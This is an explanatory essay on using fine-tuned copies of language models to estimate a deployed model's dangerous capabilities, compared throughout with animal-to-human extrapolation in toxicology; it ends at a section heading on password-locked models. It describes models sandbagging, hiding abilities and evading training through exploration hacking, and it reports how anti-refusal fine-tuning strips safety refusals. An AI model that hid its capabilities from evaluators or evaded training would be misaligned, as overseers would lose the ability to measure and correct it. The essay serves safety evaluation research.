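# Fine-tuned copies as stand-ins for a deployed AI model's dangerous capabilities

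## What the tuned copy is, and what it is meant to estimate

Companies that build large language models test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. They often test a copy of the model they release, trained a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests or otherwise holding back. They then apply the copy's result to the released model. Toxicologists make a similar inference when they dose rats to find out what a chemical does to people, and they have argued for decades about when that inference is justified.

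A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It starts from an existing model and produces a new set of weights, so the model before and the model after are two different objects, however alike they are. The *deployed model*, or the original, is the exact set of weights that users get. Its *elicitation-tuned sibling*, or just the sibling, is a copy from the same training run, fine-tuned to show capabilities that the original may refuse to show or may hide. (Elicitation is the general word for bringing out what a model can do, by training or otherwise.)

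### Cannot or will not

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested it on long-form biology questions in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. A copy that they trained to stop refusing, and also trained on biology, scored above the human expert baseline on the same test. The original model's score therefore reflected its refusals and was almost no evidence of how well it could answer.

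Evaluators can at least see when a model refuses. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines refusal as the mechanism that returns an uninformative reply to a user's query. Developers can train refusal into the model's weights or add a separate classifier that blocks the request. Fine-tuning a copy changes only the weights, not the classifier.

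A model can also fail a test without refusing to answer. It may be *sandbagging*, which means performing below its ability, either as its own strategy or because someone trained or told it to. Its wrong answers look like honest attempts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. A model might work out that a poor score suits its purposes. A developer might try to delete dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that only suppresses it. Or a bad actor might train a model to fail the specific tests that regulators care about.

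Most underperformance has more ordinary causes. In guidelines for testing AI agents, METR (2024), a nonprofit evaluator, separates "spurious" failures, which a little training or a bug fix would remove, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. Spurious failures include ethical refusals, a model's mistaken belief that it cannot use the internet, and laziness, where the model does half the task and suggests that someone else finish. Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept counts as real. METR adds a third class, "tradeoffs", where an easy fix for one kind of task would cause trouble on another. The scheme is useful, though METR describes it as informed guesswork and had not tested whether the classes behave as it expects.

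The difference between what a model cannot do and what it will not do matters because developers tie their safeguards to *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger protection. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first such policy defined capability levels, named the safeguards each one required, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. (Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.) OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI has already placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cybersecurity. A model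 would reach Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them with no human involved.

Thresholds usually refer to a person as well as a model. OpenAI's High level in biology, for instance, concerns meaningful help to novices. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the harmful outcome to a gate and each actor's expertise, money and materials to a partly built ladder. A model is dangerous to the extent that it adds rungs the actor lacked. A test score is only an input to that judgement, but if it is too low, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards, and if it is too high, the developer may restrict or shelve the model needlessly.

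### Ways of making a sibling

The best-known kind of sibling is the *helpful-only model*, which complies with all requests, either because the developer trained it to or because it never went through harmlessness training, the stage that teaches refusal. If harmlessness training is a separate, later stage, the developer can save a *snapshot* (a stored version of the model from one point in training) just before it begins, and test that. But Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case no such snapshot exists and someone has to build a helpful-only model specially. The sibling and the original then have different training histories and may differ in more than refusal. Bowen and colleagues require the unrestricted model to be at least about as capable as the deployed one on subjects where nothing triggers a refusal. This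 requirement is sensible, but the developer has to check that it is met, since nothing in the method guarantees it.

*Anti-refusal training* takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it on examples of compliance. Bowen and colleagues needed only 55 harmful requests with detailed answers to cut the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, from 85% to 6% on a standard set of harmful prompts. Wallace and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its score on a general science benchmark.

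Anti-refusal training can reward a model for complying whether or not its answer is right, so a model that sandbags can earn the reward with fluent but wrong answers. Taylor and colleagues found that this training did not restore the hidden performance of models they had trained to underperform. They also raise the possibility that it could cause sandbagging, because a model that learns only to stop refusing might learn to do the task badly instead.

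In *demonstration tuning*, the developer fine-tunes the copy on correct worked answers to the kind of task in the test, so that training penalizes bad answers. Roger and Greenblatt, writing about their experiments with models that show an ability only when given a password, explain that a sandbagging model should have difficulty resisting this training, because either it predicts the good answers as well as it can or training changes its weights until it does. The method can still fail if the demonstrations are too few or too poor. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, a single correct demonstration was enough to recover full performance, but the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging.

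That side effect is the central difficulty with demonstrations, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes it as a dilemma about how closely the training examples should resemble the test. Suppose a test measures whether a model can evade safety testing by misbehaving only when it sees the year 2024. If the training examples contain that task, the model may just learn it from them, as even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, probably could. If the developer makes the examples less like the test, the model may do its best on them and deliberately underperform only on the test. METR's rule against training a model on solutions to the test tasks protects against the crudest form of teaching, but doesn't specify how similar to the test the training examples can be.

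Another drawback of human demonstrations is that the best way for a person to do a task may not be the best way for a model. Redwood Research cites a set of AI research tasks on which the agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. A copy that imitates people could perform worse than one that works in its own way.

*Reinforcement learning on the task* does not rely on imitation. The model attempts the task many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. But training can only strengthen what the model tries. Roger and Greenblatt describe exploration hacking, in which a model evades training by never producing the good strategy, so it never receives a reward for it.

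Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what the original model could do. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a right answer in one attempt, from capability, whether a right answer is among the responses the model can produce. If a model solves a question with probability *p* in one attempt, it solves it at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, the model will nearly always fail a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred.

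Suppose training raises *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1% to 50%. Whether that counts as teaching depends on who is using the model. An attacker looking for a software exploit can run a hundred attempts and see which one works, so for that attacker the original was already fairly capable. A novice who has a hundred different laboratory protocols and no way to recognise the good one gains a great deal from the training. Comparing a tuned copy with its original therefore means little until someone specifies how many attempts are allowed and who chooses among them.

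*Malicious fine-tuning* combines these techniques with a different aim, to make a copy as capable as possible in a harmful domain and so estimate what an attacker could achieve. For biology, Wallace and colleagues combined anti-refusal data with expert biology data and training in web browsing. They attribute the resulting gains partly to the removal of refusals and partly to increased biological capability. That mixture suited their purpose, but measuring what the model could already do before fine-tuning would require separating the two effects.

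Companies differ in how much of this they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers eight developers and lists only Anthropic and OpenAI as reporting helpful-only variants.

### What the score is supposed to be about

"The deployed model's dangerous capabilities" sounds like one quantity. People use the phrase for at least three:

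- (a) what users get from the model with its safeguards on;
- (b) what the same weights do for someone who gets past refusal without any training;
- (c) what the weights could be trained to do within a stated budget.

Bowen and colleagues have data in which (a) and (b) differ. They gave four models multiple-choice chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough that the models almost never refused, which gives a rough lower bound on the knowledge in the weights. They then gave the same models openly dangerous versions of such questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got between 70% and 75% of the mild questions right. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%, so o1 would have refused ordinary users far more often despite having much the same chemical knowledge.

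What someone gets by evading refusal, (b), also varies. People evade refusals with jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the safety training, or by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking parts. They can then improve the answers without changing the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several responses, and agent scaffolds, programs that run a model through repeated steps. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty would. Malicious actors differ in whether they have the skill and computing power to use these methods, so an estimate of (b) has to assume a level of skill.

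There is also a version of (b) with no human attacker. Redwood Research distinguishes bounding what a human adversary could do with a model from bounding what the model itself might do once something in deployment "unlocks" behaviour that the tests never showed. In both cases the weights are the same and nobody trains them. A team of skilled contractors can reasonably stand in for a lone terrorist, since one can compare their numbers and skills. It is much less clear how to build a stand-in for a model that may be hiding something.

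As for (c), we can estimate what training could add only for a specified attacker and budget. Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect harmful data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such an adversary is a natural concern for a model with public weights. The concern also applies to a closed model if someone steals the weights, or if the company sells a fine-tuning service whose checks customers can get around. In its guidelines, METR aims to estimate a modest version of the same quantity, the capabilities within reach of "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement".

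The same tuned copy can estimate one of these well and another badly. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper-bound proxy for what an adversary could get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting up harmful requests. This is a reasonable estimate of (b) if the copy was neither sandbagging nor damaged by its tuning. It would greatly overstate what ordinary users get, because they meet refusals. It would probably understate what a well-funded thief could do with the weights, because the copy had not been trained specifically in biology. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss is a serious attempt to estimate (c), but it overestimates (b) by however much biology capability the training added.

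### Where the sibling's score comes from

It helps to write down everything that can push the two models apart:

*sibling's score = original's capability + taught capability − ability still withheld − ability damaged by tuning ± difference between snapshots*

"Original's capability" here means (b) at its fullest: what the released weights would score with good prompts, no further training, and no refusal or sandbagging. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a model either can or cannot do each one. The sibling's score is then exactly the number of tasks that the snapshot it was made from could do if nothing held it back, plus the tasks that the sibling can do and the snapshot could not, minus the tasks that the snapshot could do but the sibling has lost the ability to do, still declines, or fails on purpose. If that snapshot is not the released one, the difference between the two snapshots can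 also make the sibling's score higher or lower than the original's capability. Real models succeed at a task some of the time, in which case the same calculation applies to average success rates.

*Taught capability* is the hardest entry to define. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This rule is unreliable in practice because evaluators know only the results of the prompts they have tried. Taylor and colleagues planted abilities that training reliably recovered but prompting did not. An evaluator who did not know about the planting could easily have classified these abilities as absent.

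How much ability the tuned copy still withholds depends on how wide a range of tasks the model holds back on. Redwood Research argues that an aversion to harm probably shows up across many tasks, so helpful-only training will encounter and remove it, while sandbagging could be limited to a few strategically important tests that the training doesn't cover.

Fine-tuning may have damaged the two smallest Llama models that Bowen and colleagues tuned. In the smallest, refusals on open-ended chemistry questions fell from 74% to 8%, which should have given it more chances to be right, but its accuracy fell from 15% to 5%. The next smallest model's accuracy fell from 18% to 8%. Multiple-choice scores held steady, but these two models scored between 22% and 29% on questions with four options, which is close to guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. The evidence for damage is weak, though.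 There were 39 open-ended questions, so ten percentage points is about four answers. Bowen and colleagues themselves distrust the measure, and the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 15% to 23%.

The snapshot term may often be small. Wallace and colleagues ran their evaluations on a near-final version of gpt-oss. They say it had similar capabilities to the final version, but warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which describes the release version.

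Here is the account with invented numbers, for a test of 100 tasks:

| Entry (all figures invented) | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Original's capability, with nothing held back | 50 |
| Difference between snapshots | −3 |
| Taught capability | +14 |
| Ability still withheld | −8 |
| Ability damaged by tuning | −3 |
| Sibling's score | 50 |

The sibling looks like a perfect stand-in, but it is wrong about up to 28 tasks. The developer sees only the bottom row. Running the sibling on ten times as many tasks of the same kind would make the 50 in that row more precise, but the errors in the rows above would remain.

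The total also doesn't show which tasks changed. Suppose the 14 taught tasks are textbook questions close to the training examples, and the 8 withheld ones concern making a virus more transmissible. The total would then be correct but give a misleading account of the danger. It would also be correct only as an estimate of (b). If the released model, refusing most of the time, completes 4 of the tasks for ordinary users, the sibling's score overstates (a) by 46. If a million dollars of further training would raise the weights' score to 72, the sibling's score understates (c) by 22.

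A lucky result for one model does not carry over to the next. Suppose the developer's threshold is 45, and a new release has the same underlying capability as the last one, 50. To avoid teaching the test, the developer picks training examples that resemble it less, and taught capability drops to 2. The new examples also miss some of the subjects on which the model holds back, so withheld ability rises to 15. With the other entries unchanged, the sibling scores 50 − 3 + 2 − 15 − 3 = 31, well below the threshold, even though the new model is as dangerous as the last one.

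## How toxicology judges whether an animal can stand in for a person

When a chemical harms a rat, toxicologists have two ways of deciding whether the result applies to people. They can check whether the chemical acts through the same mechanism in both species, or they can count how often earlier animal results matched what later happened to people.

### Face, construct and predictive validity

Most of the vocabulary comes from psychiatry. In 1984 Paul Willner proposed three criteria for judging how well an animal model of depression, such as a rat stressed until it stops seeking rewards, represents the patient. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, trace how the field adopted his criteria. An earlier list, from 1964, covered mainly practical qualities such as speed and simplicity, because it was meant for screening drugs quickly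 rather than reproducing an illness.

*Face validity* is outward resemblance. A rat that has lost interest in rewards looks something like a depressed person who no longer enjoys anything. *Construct validity* is whether the stand-in produces its result through the same mechanism as the target. Willner took the idea from Cronbach and Meehl, who had developed it for psychological tests thirty years earlier. *Predictive validity* is whether the stand-in's results match the target's in cases where people know both. Willner used the term more narrowly, for whether an animal model correctly distinguishes drugs that relieve depression in people from drugs that don't, and later researchers widened it.

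An animal model can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. Rodents placed in water eventually stop struggling, and antidepressants make them struggle for longer. Belzung and Lemoine judge that this forced swimming test reproduces only one symptom of depression but predicts the effects of drugs well. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* (Sjoberg, 2017) describes a strain of rat with high blood pressure that tends to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, as patients with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder do. Research suggests that the patients do this to shorten the total wait. Researchers can't tell a rat when the session will end, so the experiment can't show whether the rat chooses for the same reason.

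Some researchers consider predictive validity crucial, while others put construct validity far above it. Van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009), in *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*, favour construct validity because it tests the theory needed to interpret the animal data. In safety testing, which matters more probably depends on how new the next case is. If a new drug resembles fifty earlier ones, their record is a good guide whatever the mechanism. If it works in a way that none of them did, that record may not apply, and testers have to rely mostly on what they know about the mechanism.

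Belzung and Lemoine propose a longer list, with five main criteria that divide into nine. They ask whether the species and the strain are each suitable, and whether the animal became ill as patients do, through early experience and a later trigger. They then ask whether the mechanism of the illness is the same, whether the animal's behaviour and biological markers resemble the patient's, and whether causes and treatments have the same effects in both. This list separates the mechanism from its visible effects. The same fault in a brain system can produce different symptoms in two species, since other systems also affect behaviour.

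Toxicologists borrowed these terms from research on disease, and the fit isn't perfect. The animals in a toxicity test usually start out healthy, so there is no illness for them to resemble. Predictive validity has to mean that the chemicals that harm the animals are the same ones that harm people. But van der Staay and colleagues list toxicity testing among the uses of normal animals, and their general rule suits it: researchers validate an interpretation of the animal data for a specific use, and no animal is valid for every purpose.

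*Translational validity* is whether a laboratory result still holds in the setting where the decision applies. Van der Staay and colleagues discuss much the same thing as external validity. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) lists the main differences between testing drugs in animals and using them in patients. Laboratory animals are young, healthy and genetically alike, and they receive one drug at doses up into the toxic range. Patients are of all ages, usually ill, and often taking other drugs as well.

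### The extrapolator's circle

Construct validity is hard to establish because researchers usually have to argue from partial resemblance. Sjoberg describes a common pattern in which researchers find result A in both people and animals, then find result B in the animals and conclude that people would show B too. That conclusion is safe only if whatever connects A to B works the same way in people.

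In *Brute Science* (1996), the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argue that animals often don't predict how people will respond. They hold that an animal can predict a human response only if the two share the relevant causes and there is no *causal disanalogy*, meaning no other difference between them that affects the outcome. Because evolution has shaped each species as a whole, they expect such differences even where individual parts look alike. They accept that animal research can suggest hypotheses about people but deny that it can settle them.

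Differences in drug metabolism between species give some reason to doubt that animal tests predict toxicity in people. Bailey, Thew and Balls (2014), in *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology*, review the cytochrome P450 enzymes, which probably help break down more than 90% of drugs. These enzymes typically share 75–80% of their amino-acid sequence, but changing a single amino acid can alter what an enzyme does, and the amount of one of them in the cell differs 25-fold between certain species.

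Still, LaFollette and Shanks's condition is too strict as it stands. Any two people also differ in ways that affect how they respond to a drug, but doctors still learn from trials on other people. The differences matter only if they are large enough to change the answer, and to find that out, researchers seem to need to know already how people respond.

Daniel Steel discusses this difficulty as the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). If researchers can learn that the rat is a good model only by observing the effect in people, the rat study is unnecessary. Steel proposes comparing mechanisms at selected stages. Researchers first work out the steps that lead from exposure to harm in the animal, then examine people only at the steps where the species are most likely to differ. They can often skip early steps, because an early difference that matters should show up later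 in the chain.

One of Steel's main examples is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on stored food. Small doses cause liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant, so researchers would make opposite predictions for people depending on which species they used. Liver enzymes convert aflatoxin into a reactive form. Other enzymes neutralize some of it, and some of the rest binds to DNA. Mice neutralize the reactive form far better than rats do. Researchers can establish from human tissue, without waiting for anyone to develop cancer, that the human liver is closer to the rat's at that step. This makes the rat the better guide, though it doesn't show how large the human risk is.

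The method depends on choosing the right steps to compare. Van Norman (2019), in *Limitations of Animal Studies for Predicting Toxicity in Clinical Trials*, recounts the trial of TGN1412, an antibody for autoimmune disease. Six volunteers received 1/500th of the dose that had been safe in animals, and all six became critically ill. The antibody binds to CD28, a receptor on immune cells, and the part it binds to is the same in people and in the monkeys that had received the drug. Comparing only the receptor would therefore have missed the difference that Eastwood and colleagues identified in 2010, which is that one class of human immune cells carries the receptor and the same class in those monkeys does not.

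Olson and colleagues made one routine comparison of this kind, checking whether animals and people broke a drug down into the same main products. Where these data existed, the products matched for 86% of the human toxicities that the animals had missed, and for 89% of all the human toxicities, whether or not the animals had missed them. Because these rates are so close, matching metabolism would have been little help in deciding which animal results to trust.

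### What the 71% measures

*Concordance* is the rate at which the stand-in and the target agree. Researchers can measure it without understanding the mechanism, but they have to decide which cases to count, and the rate means little unless they report which cases those were.

The best-known figure comes from Olson and colleagues. Twelve drug companies supplied cases in which a drug under development had caused significant toxicity in people, meaning toxicity that ended development, limited the dose, required monitoring of drug levels, or restricted who could take the drug. The cases included 221 toxicities from 150 compounds. The companies' toxicologists then went back to the animal studies and, with the clinicians, judged whether the drug had affected the same organ in the animals.

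The animal studies had caught 71% of the human toxicities. Non-rodents, mostly dogs, caught 63%, and rodents, mostly rats, caught 43%. Both groups caught 36% of the toxicities, and non-rodents caught another 27% that rodents missed, so the rodent studies added only seven percentage points to what the non-rodent studies found. (These shares add up to 70%, which is the figure in the paper's detailed results.)

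Rates for individual organs varied widely around the average. Animal tests detected 91% of the toxicities affecting the blood, 85% of those affecting the gut, and 80% of those affecting the heart and circulation, but only 17 of 31 in the liver and 5 of 14 in the skin. Liver and skin problems were among those that most often ended a drug's development. These figures may also overstate the agreement between animals and people, because the experts who reviewed the data had to count any disturbance of the same organ system as a match. Diarrhoea in a dog, for example, might match nausea in a person.

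The most important limitation is that every case in the sample began with harm in people. The 71% is the share of known human harms that animals also showed, so it doesn't measure how often animals show harms that people don't. Bailey and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary test that indicates toxicity for every compound. It would score 100% on Olson's sample but would be no better than dismissing all compounds from the outset. Olson and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and explain that they left out harmless cases because collecting them would have taken too much work.

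Earlier decisions had also shaped the sample, because compounds that look too toxic in animals never reach people. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 reply in a debate about why drugs fail, points out that nobody knows what those compounds would have done in people. So their removal is not evidence that animal tests sort drugs correctly. Van Norman gives two examples of drugs that such tests could have discarded. Penicillin kills guinea pigs and aspirin harms the embryos of rats and rhesus monkeys, but both came into use before animal testing was compulsory.

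### One table, several kinds of agreement

To measure false alarms, researchers need cases without human harm as well as cases with it. Monticello, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, built a database that contains both. It covers 182 molecules and pairs the animal results with observations from phase I trials, the earliest tests in people, organ system by organ system. Their published percentages correspond to roughly these counts per 1,000 comparisons:

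| | Harm in people | No harm in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No harm in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The standard statistics all come from these four inner cells:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of human harms that the animals also showed: 96 of 200, or 48%.
- *Specificity* is the share of cases harmless to people in which the animals were also unharmed: 672 of 800, or 84%.
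- *Positive predictive value* is the share of animal alarms that turned out to be right about people: 96 of 224, or 43%.
- *Negative predictive value* is the share of clean animal results that turned out to be right about people: 672 of 776, or 87%. (Monticello and colleagues report 86%, and the difference is due to rounding.)
- The *positive likelihood ratio* is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.48 ÷ 0.16 = 3.0. An animal alarm was three times as common where people came to harm as where they did not.
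- The *inverse negative likelihood ratio* is specificity ÷ (1 − sensitivity), here 0.84 ÷ 0.52 = 1.6. A clean animal result was 1.6 times as common where people were unharmed as where they came to harm. (Medical textbooks usually print the ratio the other way up, as 0.62.)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the test result carries no information. Toxicologists generally consider a ratio above 10 strong.

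"Concordance" could refer to several of these figures. It could also mean overall agreement, which is 77% (768 of 1,000) and is probably the least useful measure. Predicting "no harm" every time, without using the animal results, would be right in 800 cases but miss all 200 harms.

### How a reassuring result can add little

Monticello and colleagues conclude, based on the negative predictive value, that finding no toxicity in animals strongly predicts finding none in people. Bailey and Balls (2019), in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, discuss two papers by industry scientists and maintain that no published evidence supports using animal tests to make first human trials safe. Much of this disagreement is about which statistic to use.

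In the table, 80% of the comparisons involved no harm to people. A clean animal result raises that to 87%, so most of the reassurance comes from the starting rate. The likelihood ratio, here 1.6, measures what the test itself adds. A starting probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 1.6 gives about 6.5 to 1, or 87%.

The negative predictive value also depends on the group of drugs. Suppose the same tests, with the same sensitivity and specificity, are run on a riskier class in which 70% of comparisons involve harm to people. The odds of no harm start at 3 to 7, and multiplying by 1.6 brings them to about 0.7 to 1. A clean animal result then leaves only a 41% chance of no harm to people.

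Bailey and colleagues calculated likelihood ratios from records of 2,366 drugs. For each type of adverse effect, they compared the drugs for which it was recorded in people with those for which it was recorded in rats, mice or rabbits. They then compared the results with their earlier figures for dogs. The last column below follows their example of a compound that has a 70% chance of being harmless to people before animal tests, and then shows no sign of toxicity in those tests.

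| Species | Median positive likelihood ratio | Median inverse negative likelihood ratio | 70% chance of no harm becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 253 | 1.82 | 81% |
| Mouse | 203 | 1.39 | 76% |
| Rabbit | 101 | 1.12 | 72% |
| Dog | 28 | 1.10 | 72% |

In these data, seeing an adverse effect in animals was strong evidence that a drug would cause it in people, but not seeing it was only weak evidence that the drug wouldn't. An effect with exactly the dog's two ratios would have a specificity of about 99.7% and a sensitivity of about 9%. Dogs would almost never show the effect for a drug that didn't cause it in people, but they would miss it for about 91% of the drugs that did.

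Bailey and colleagues, who worked for or with groups opposed to animal testing, conclude that animal tests are little better than a coin toss for deciding whether a drug should go on to people. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Each ratio concerns one type of effect, but their worked example applies the median ratio to the absence of any toxic effect. Many of the ratios also rest on few drugs. On average, a third of the effect types in each species were recorded for ten or fewer drugs. They dealt with this by removing rare effects, which lowered the positive ratios and left the inverse negative ratios low.

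Bailey and colleagues rely on their data supplier's assurance that a missing record shows a real absence of effect. But if nobody examined the dogs' eyes, no eye damage will be on record, and the dog tests will appear to have missed a drug that damages human eyes. Such gaps would make animal tests seem less sensitive than they are.

Clean results were also weak evidence in a much larger analysis, *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026). Liu and Fan, who both work at Johnson & Johnson, combined two commercial databases covering 7,565 drugs and found that most inverse negative ratios were close to 1, meaning that a clean animal result barely changed the odds of the effect in people. They describe their counts of true negatives as estimates because nobody measures or reports every possible effect of every drug, so gaps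 in the records could also be weakening their result. An earlier study, *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals* (Clark and Steger-Hartmann, 2018), used 3,290 approved drugs and formulations, which left out drugs whose harms kept them off the market. Liu and Fan included drugs still under investigation, which reduces that bias but does not remove it.

Alarms predicted human harm much better when the effect was specific. When Liu and Fan grouped effects by organ system, the positive ratio exceeded 10 only for infections. The ratio was 2.2 for the broad label "hepatotoxicity", meaning liver poisoning of any kind, but 322 for immune-mediated hepatitis, one particular kind of liver damage. Broad labels mix several mechanisms, and animals may share only some of them with people.

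Some useful warnings didn't resemble the human effect. Rats can't vomit, but for small-molecule drugs, inflammation of the stomach lining in rats had a positive likelihood ratio of about 30 for vomiting in people. A researcher who relied on face validity would have looked for vomiting in the rats, found none, and reported no problem.

Dose complicates all these comparisons, since animals often receive far more of a drug than patients do. When Liu and Fan repeated their analysis using only cases in which blood levels in animals and people were within a factor of ten, the number of effects with a statistically significant association fell from 850 to 94. One of the two databases has no blood levels and the restricted analysis had much less data, so the drop doesn't mean the other associations were false.

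Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Animal to human translation*, found that published rates of success in carrying results from animals to people ranged from 0 to 100%, so no single rate summarizes this literature. The rates vary partly because researchers define success differently. In one comparison, animal tests were 74% accurate at predicting whether a substance would sensitize human skin, but 45% accurate at placing it in one of five grades of potency.

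Animal results also vary from one run to the next. Van Norman cites a review of more than 800,000 animal studies on 350 chemicals, in which toxicity was repeatable only 70% of the time within the same species. This variation limits how well an animal test can match human results, however similar the biology. The US National Academies' 2023 report *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* therefore examined both how much tests on laboratory mammals vary and how well they agree with human evidence.

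### When the stand-in is a copy

A fine-tuned copy is much closer to its original than a rat is to a person, because fine-tuning usually leaves nearly all of the weights close to their original values. A better comparison is between a genetically altered mouse and an ordinary mouse of the same strain. Van der Staay and colleagues use a definition of an animal model that covers this case, since it includes predictions about the same species under different conditions. The species and strain also match about as well as they could by Belzung and Lemoine's criteria.

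But models with similar weights can behave differently, just as enzymes with similar amino-acid sequences can do different things. A small change in the right place can have a large effect, as when Bowen and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with a few dozen examples.

The larger difficulty is that developers fine-tune the copy to change the same performance they want to measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know how fast ordinary mice can run and tests a littermate genetically altered to do well on a treadmill. The littermate's speed is good evidence about ordinary mice if the alteration removed a fear of the treadmill, but not if it added muscle, and the researcher can't tell which happened from the speed alone. Removing a model's refusals is like removing the fear, and teaching it a capability is like adding muscle.

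Face validity is little help, because a model that is sandbagging looks like one that lacks the capability. A fine-tuned copy that learned its answers from the tuning examples lacks construct validity, even if its score happens to match what the original could achieve. A copy with good construct and predictive validity may still have poor translational validity if the decision is about what ordinary users get with the safeguards on.

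Toxicologists may not give people a suspected poison just to check whether results in rats hold for humans, but evaluators have the great advantage that they can test the original model as often as necessary. In a *bridging test*, the evaluator compares the scores of the fine-tuned copy and the original on the same questions. On harmless tasks, where the original has no evident reason to underperform, a bridging test can show whether tuning damaged the copy or made it more capable in general.

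The original's score on dangerous tasks is harder to interpret because the model may be refusing or sandbagging. Patients may behave differently in a trial, but their livers don't process a drug differently to influence the result. If the sibling scores 60 and the original scores 20, the 40-point gap could be ability the original withheld, ability the tuning taught, or some of each.

The extrapolator's circle therefore applies to siblings too. An evaluator can't tell whether the sibling's score fits the original without knowing the original's full ability, and an evaluator who knew that wouldn't need the sibling. Steel's method helps up to a point. Attacking a piece of software involves reading the code, finding a flaw, planning how to use it and writing a program to do so. An evaluator can compare the sibling with the original on reading code and finding bugs in harmless software. If they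 match there, tuning probably didn't produce a large general gain in programming skill. But Steel advises looking where differences are most likely, which for a sibling is the openly harmful step, and that is also where the original's behaviour is least informative.

The same statistics apply to fine-tuned copies and can mislead in the same ways. If a developer looks back at the models that proved dangerous after release and calculates the share whose copies gave warning, the result is a sensitivity, like Olson's 71%, and doesn't measure false alarms. If the developer also withholds every model whose copy scores high, it may never learn which alarms were false. A tuning method that taught every copy to pass the test would have perfect sensitivity but no specificity, because it would flag every safe model too.

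How reassuring a clean result is also depends on how common the dangerous capability is among models. Suppose, for illustration, that tests on siblings had the same sensitivity and specificity as the animal tests of Monticello and colleagues. If one model in five had the capability, a clean result would leave a 13% chance that the deployed model had it. If seven in ten did, the chance would be 59%. As models become more capable, a clean result that was fairly reassuring for one generation may be much less so for the next, even if the test is no worse.

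Developers also have far fewer cases to count. Olson and colleagues had 150 compounds, and Liu and Fan had thousands. A company releases a small number of models and may change its tuning method between them. Even if it puts a thousand questions to a sibling, it learns about only one pair of models. Filling in the table also requires knowing what each original can really do. Researchers learn what a drug does by watching patients, but when a model may be hiding an ability, the most direct way to know is to plant that ability oneself.

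## Experiments in which the hidden capability was planted

Researchers who plant a hidden capability in a model know how well it performs when it isn't hiding the capability, so they can measure how much of that performance each method recovers. These experiments are the closest the field has to a study of predictive validity.

The results are easiest to compare as a share of the gap:

*share recovered = (score after elicitation − score while hiding) ÷ (full score − score while hiding)*

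If a model scores 20 while hiding a capability and 70 otherwise, and its fine-tuned copy scores 60, fine-tuning recovered 40 of the 50 missing points, or 80%. A share above 100% means the copy scored above the model's known full score.

Nearly all the models in these experiments have a hidden capability, just as every drug in Olson and colleagues' sample had harmed people. The experiments therefore mostly measure a method's sensitivity. To learn about false alarms, researchers also have to fine-tune models that have no hidden capability, and few did.

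### Building a password lock

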